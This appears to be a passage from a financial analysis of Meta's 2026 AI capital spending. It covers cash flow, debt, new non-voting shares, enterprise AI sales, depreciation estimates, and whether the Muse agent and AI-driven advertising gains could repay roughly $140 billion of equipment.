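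Meta's competitors are also adding computing capacity, which could reduce the price Meta gets for any computing it sells. Melissa Otto, head of research at Visible Alpha, which collects analysts' forecasts, expects industry-wide spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027, Gerut reported.

### The strain on cash

Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter because capital expenditure rose more than cash from operations. Cash from operations rose $2.8 billion from a year earlier to $32.8 billion, while capital expenditure rose $15.5 billion to $34.9 billion.

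The August settlement over teenagers' mental health had a much larger effect on profit. Meta's operating profit fell 37% to $13 billion, but without the $9.89 billion charge it would have been about $22.9 billion, 11% more than a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) put the quarter's net profit at almost 50% below investors' expectations. But Meta will pay the states about $18 billion over the next decade, though the exact amount depends partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. Most of the payments will come in later years, so the settlement probably explains little of the third quarter's negative free cash flow.

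Meta's free cash flow will probably be worse in the fourth quarter, even though the company expects record revenue of $73–76 billion. If operations generated $40 billion and Meta kept to its spending plan, it would be between minus $9 billion and minus $19 billion.

Meta has large reserves, but they no longer exceed its debt. At the end of 2025 it had $81.6 billion in cash and marketable securities and $58.7 billion of long-term debt, a surplus of about $23 billion. It borrowed another $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and by the end of September it had $82.4 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion of debt. The $25 billion privacy penalty in New Mexico, which Meta is appealing, would use up almost a third of the reserves.

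Meta is also returning less money to shareholders. It reports spending $22.9 billion on share buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. It still pays dividends of about $1.35 billion a quarter.

### Borrowing, partners and new shares

Meta plans to pay for its AI investments from its operations, investment-grade debt, partnerships and the sale of shares, according to Eastmoney's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元 计划通过股权融资等方式支持AI投资* (2026). Its operations generated about $97 billion in the first nine months of the year, $11 billion more than its capital expenditure, but all of that surplus came from the first half.

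One of the partners is the investment company BlackRock. In July it and Meta announced a venture to develop a data centre in El Paso, Texas, that can draw a gigawatt of power. Such a venture reduces Meta's upfront cost, but the partner will expect a return, so Meta is likely to pay more over the life of the building.

Meta will also cut spending on virtual reality, where its Reality Labs division expects to lose $18–19 billion in 2026. 杨 reported that Meta expects the loss to shrink to about $15 billion in 2027. That saving of $3–4 billion would equal less than 3% of the 2026 capital expenditure.

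Meta plans to create Class C shares in January 2027. They will trade on the stock market but carry no votes. The company says it could use them to raise money, buy other businesses and pay staff. The change will work like a two-for-one split. Someone with 100 shares worth $600 each would have 100 voting and 100 non-voting shares, worth roughly $300 each if investors put little value on the vote.

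The split raises no money, but Meta could later sell more of the new shares without reducing Zuckerberg's majority of the votes. According to Eastmoney's summary of the October results call, Meta said it had no specific plans to raise money with them. But EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) describes a filing to shareholders that mentions a potential need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. A need on that scale would mean Meta expects to spend more than the cash from its operations for some time.

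### What the computers do

Zuckerberg told analysts in July that a substantial amount of Meta's computing power goes into training models. The rest serves advertising and recommendations, new consumer products, and sales to businesses. He gave no percentages, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $140 billion is for Muse.

Meta's advertising business uses computing power to choose from millions of posts and advertisements each time someone opens an app. Language models now process every public Instagram post and Reel (a short video) to identify its subject and tone, and the recommendation systems use the results. Li said in July that Meta still did not have enough computers for all the profitable uses it could find in its existing business.

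A chip that is running Muse cannot select advertisements at the same time. Training is different because once Meta has trained Muse Wonder, it can use copies of the model in Muse, in its advertising systems and in the services it sells to developers. If Muse failed, Meta would lose much of its investment in the agent but could still use the model elsewhere.

Zuckerberg relies on this flexibility to justify building early. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he argued that Meta should have capacity ready in case AI improves quickly. If it improves more slowly, he said, Meta can use the spare computers in its core business or build less until it needs the extra capacity.

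His argument works better for buildings than for chips. A data centre can last decades, but the servers inside it become outdated within several years whether Meta uses them or not. If a fifth of the equipment Meta buys in 2026 stood idle for a year, that equipment would lose about $4.7 billion in value without producing any return.

### Selling AI to businesses

Meta hopes that other companies will pay for some of its computers. *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind* (Estrada, 2026) describes this as a bet that Meta's models, agents and tools can help it break into the market for business software. Apart from advertising, Meta has never sold much to companies, and Zuckerberg acknowledged in July that serving them would require "a somewhat different muscle".

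In October Zuckerberg announced an enterprise platform, led by CJ Desai, that brings these services together. He reasoned that training a model is a large fixed cost, so Meta should find as many profitable uses for the finished model as it can. If a model costs $1 billion to train and Meta earns 10 cents per task after running costs, Meta needs 10 billion tasks to recover the training cost, whether they come from Muse users or insurance companies.

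The table shows how large Meta's businesses outside advertising and virtual reality have become.

| Business | Known size | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions | main causes of growth in "other revenue" | $1.1 billion in the third quarter for all "other revenue" |
| Agents that talk to a business's customers | over 1 million businesses a week in July | not disclosed |
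| Access to Muse models for developers | on sale since July | not disclosed |
| Muse Code | on sale to programmers | not disclosed |
| Enterprise platform | announced in October | not disclosed |
| Direct sales of computing power | offers well above what Meta paid | no confirmed sales |

If Meta counts all these sales as "other revenue", as seems likely, they totaled no more than $1.1 billion in the third quarter. Other revenue grew by about $0.4 billion, or 59%, in a year, while advertising revenue grew by $13 billion.

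Paid messaging, in which companies pay to message customers on WhatsApp, is the most established of these businesses. It depends little on frontier models, so its growth is weak evidence that companies want Meta's AI. The business agents, which Meta charges for through a mix of subscriptions and volume-based pricing, are a more direct test of that demand.

Direct sales of computing power could grow fastest because Meta already has offers. But Zuckerberg expects much higher profit margins from selling what the models produce than from renting out the machines, and he told analysts that it would be "foolish" to sell all the computing power for a short-term profit. His choice makes sense if enough people buy the products. Rental contracts would bring in less money, but with much more certainty.

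### When new revenue might arrive

In July, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked which of the new businesses would grow large enough in 2026 or 2027 to show investors a return. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic about meaningful growth in all of them and did not choose one.

Meta was a little more specific in October. According to Eastmoney's summary of Li and Zuckerberg's answers to questions, AI businesses may begin to add revenue in 2027 but will take longer to become large. Yicai reported that, in Li's quarterly outlook, Meta also said it expected strong growth in total revenue in 2027 because of new AI products and the effect of AI on its existing business.

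That forecast will be easy to check, but investors would need separate figures for the new products to know whether those had contributed. If revenue grows by 25% in 2027 because advertising does well, Meta will have been right even if Muse earns almost nothing.

Returns that start in 2027 would also come well after much of the spending. Meta pays for a data centre while building it, before it can use the servers. It may use equipment bought in late 2026 mainly between 2027 and 2032.

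### Spreading $140 billion over six years

If Meta depreciated the $140 billion evenly over six years, it would charge about $23.3 billion a year against its profits.

Six years is a rough assumption. In its annual report for 2024, Meta said it would depreciate most servers and network equipment over five and a half years. If it spent the whole $140 billion on such equipment, yearly depreciation would be $25.5 billion. But Meta depreciates buildings over longer periods, up to about 30 years. If 70% of the money went to servers and 30% to buildings, yearly depreciation would be $19.2 billion, with $17.8 billion for the servers and $1.4 billion for the buildings. Meta would have to replace the servers after five and a half years, while most of the buildings' cost would still be on its books.

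Electricity adds relatively little. A data centre that draws a full gigawatt all year uses about $525 million worth, assuming a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Meta also has to pay for staff, maintenance, rented cloud computers and other companies' AI models, none of which is in the $140 billion.

The $23.3 billion also excludes any return for investors. If they wanted 10% a year, Meta would need about $32 billion annually for six years, after running costs.

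These amounts can be compared with what Muse might earn. In the earlier examples, 5% of accounts subscribe and sellers pay a 3% fee, so Muse would earn $21.60 in subscriptions and $18 in fees per account each year. The table shows the totals for different numbers of accounts, before computing costs.

| Accounts and assumptions | Subscriptions | Fees | Total | Share of $23.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
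| 10 million | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion | 1.7% |
| 100 million | $2.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.0 billion | 17% |
| 1 billion | $21.6 billion | $18.0 billion | $39.6 billion | 170% |
| 1 billion, with 1% subscribing and a 1% fee | $4.3 billion | $6.0 billion | $10.3 billion | 44% |

The example assumes that users behave like early American customers. On that assumption, a billion Muse accounts could pay for all of Meta's 2026 equipment with $16 billion to spare. Many of the next 990 million users would have less money to spend, so the last row, with fewer subscribers and lower fees, may be closer to what a worldwide service could earn.

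The comparison is also less favourable if Muse takes time to grow. Suppose it grew steadily from 10 million accounts to a billion over six years and earned $39.60 a year from each. It would average about 505 million accounts and bring in about $120 billion in total. That is less than the $140 billion Meta spent at the start, even before running costs, and Meta would have to replace most of the servers by then.

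The $140 billion is also only one year's spending. If Meta spent the same again in 2027, depreciation on the equipment from 2025, 2026 and 2027 would be almost $59 billion a year under the six-year assumption. That is more than twice Meta's annualised depreciation and amortisation in the second quarter of 2026.

### How much Muse has to repay

Muse would have to earn back the full $140 billion only if Meta had spent all of it on Muse. If Muse used a fifth of the equipment, its share of the yearly cost would be about $4.7 billion. At $39.60 per account, it would need about 118 million accounts to cover that, before running costs. That is almost twelve times as many as it had in October, but it seems far more achievable than a billion.

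Because Muse shares models with Meta's other products, any division of the training cost among them is partly arbitrary. Suppose Meta trained a model for $2 billion, and Muse earned $400 million more than it cost to run. Muse would make a $200 million profit if Meta assigned it a tenth of the training cost and lose $600 million if Meta assigned it half, but Meta would have the same amount of money either way.

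To decide whether to keep Muse, Meta could ask how much it would save by closing it. It could not recover what it had spent on training, but it could give the chips to another business or rent them out. If a group of chips could earn $3 billion a year in rent, Muse would have to be worth more than that, including any benefit to Meta's other products, to justify keeping them. This threshold rises and falls with other companies' demand for computing power, which is high now.

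The whole programme could still be unprofitable even if Muse passes that test. Meta trained such expensive models and planned for more than a billion users because it expected personal agents to become a very large business. If they do not, Meta can use some of the computing capacity for advertising, but each additional computer is likely to improve the advertisements by less than the one before.

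### Gains in advertising

Advertising revenue was $13 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. At that rate, Meta would earn an extra $52 billion a year, more than twice the $23.3 billion that its 2026 equipment would cost. If AI caused half of the growth, advertising alone could cover the equipment, though perhaps not the running costs.

But Meta's revenue had also grown by 26% in the third quarter of 2025, before the company nearly doubled its capital spending. The extra spending has therefore not yet raised the growth rate, though it may have prevented a slowdown, since 26% growth is harder for a larger company to achieve. Much of the new equipment was also not yet in use. Revenue grew for other reasons too. Meta attributed the higher price of its ads partly to a stronger economy, and the larger number of ads to more users, more time spent in the apps and changes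 in where it places ads.

Small differences in AI's effect on advertising revenue would change the answer. Meta's advertising revenue is about $252 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If the 2026 equipment raised that by 10%, it would bring in about $25 billion and pay for itself. A 3% increase would bring in less than $8 billion. Nobody could tell these two cases apart by looking at Meta's total revenue.

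Meta has better evidence from its own experiments, because it can give a new system to some users and compare them with others. In October Li said that one improvement had increased the time people spent watching Reels on Instagram by more than 4%. A new method of selecting videos added another 1% on Facebook. In July she reported that language models had raised certain purchases and other actions in advertisers' apps by 1% in early tests on Instagram, and that a larger set of improvements had raised conversions on Facebook by 15.7%.

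These results give good reason to believe AI improves the business, but they cannot be converted directly into a return on $140 billion. People may watch more videos without buying anything. If an advertiser gets 15.7% more sales from the same number of advertisements, it may raise its spending by 15.7%, by less, or not at all. Some of the gain may come from better methods that would have worked on the old computers.

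Meta's figure for Advantage+, its set of automated advertising tools, has the same limitation. By July, advertisers were spending through Advantage+ at an annual rate of more than $75 billion, but many of them would otherwise have bought Meta ads manually, so only the additional spending is a return on the technology.

The same problem makes Muse's own return harder to measure. Meta is testing Muse Wonder on its advertising systems. If the model raised advertising revenue by 1%, Meta would earn an extra $2.5 billion a year, more than six times what Muse brings in at 10 million accounts in the example. Meta could credit that money to advertising, or use it to justify charging Muse less for training the model.
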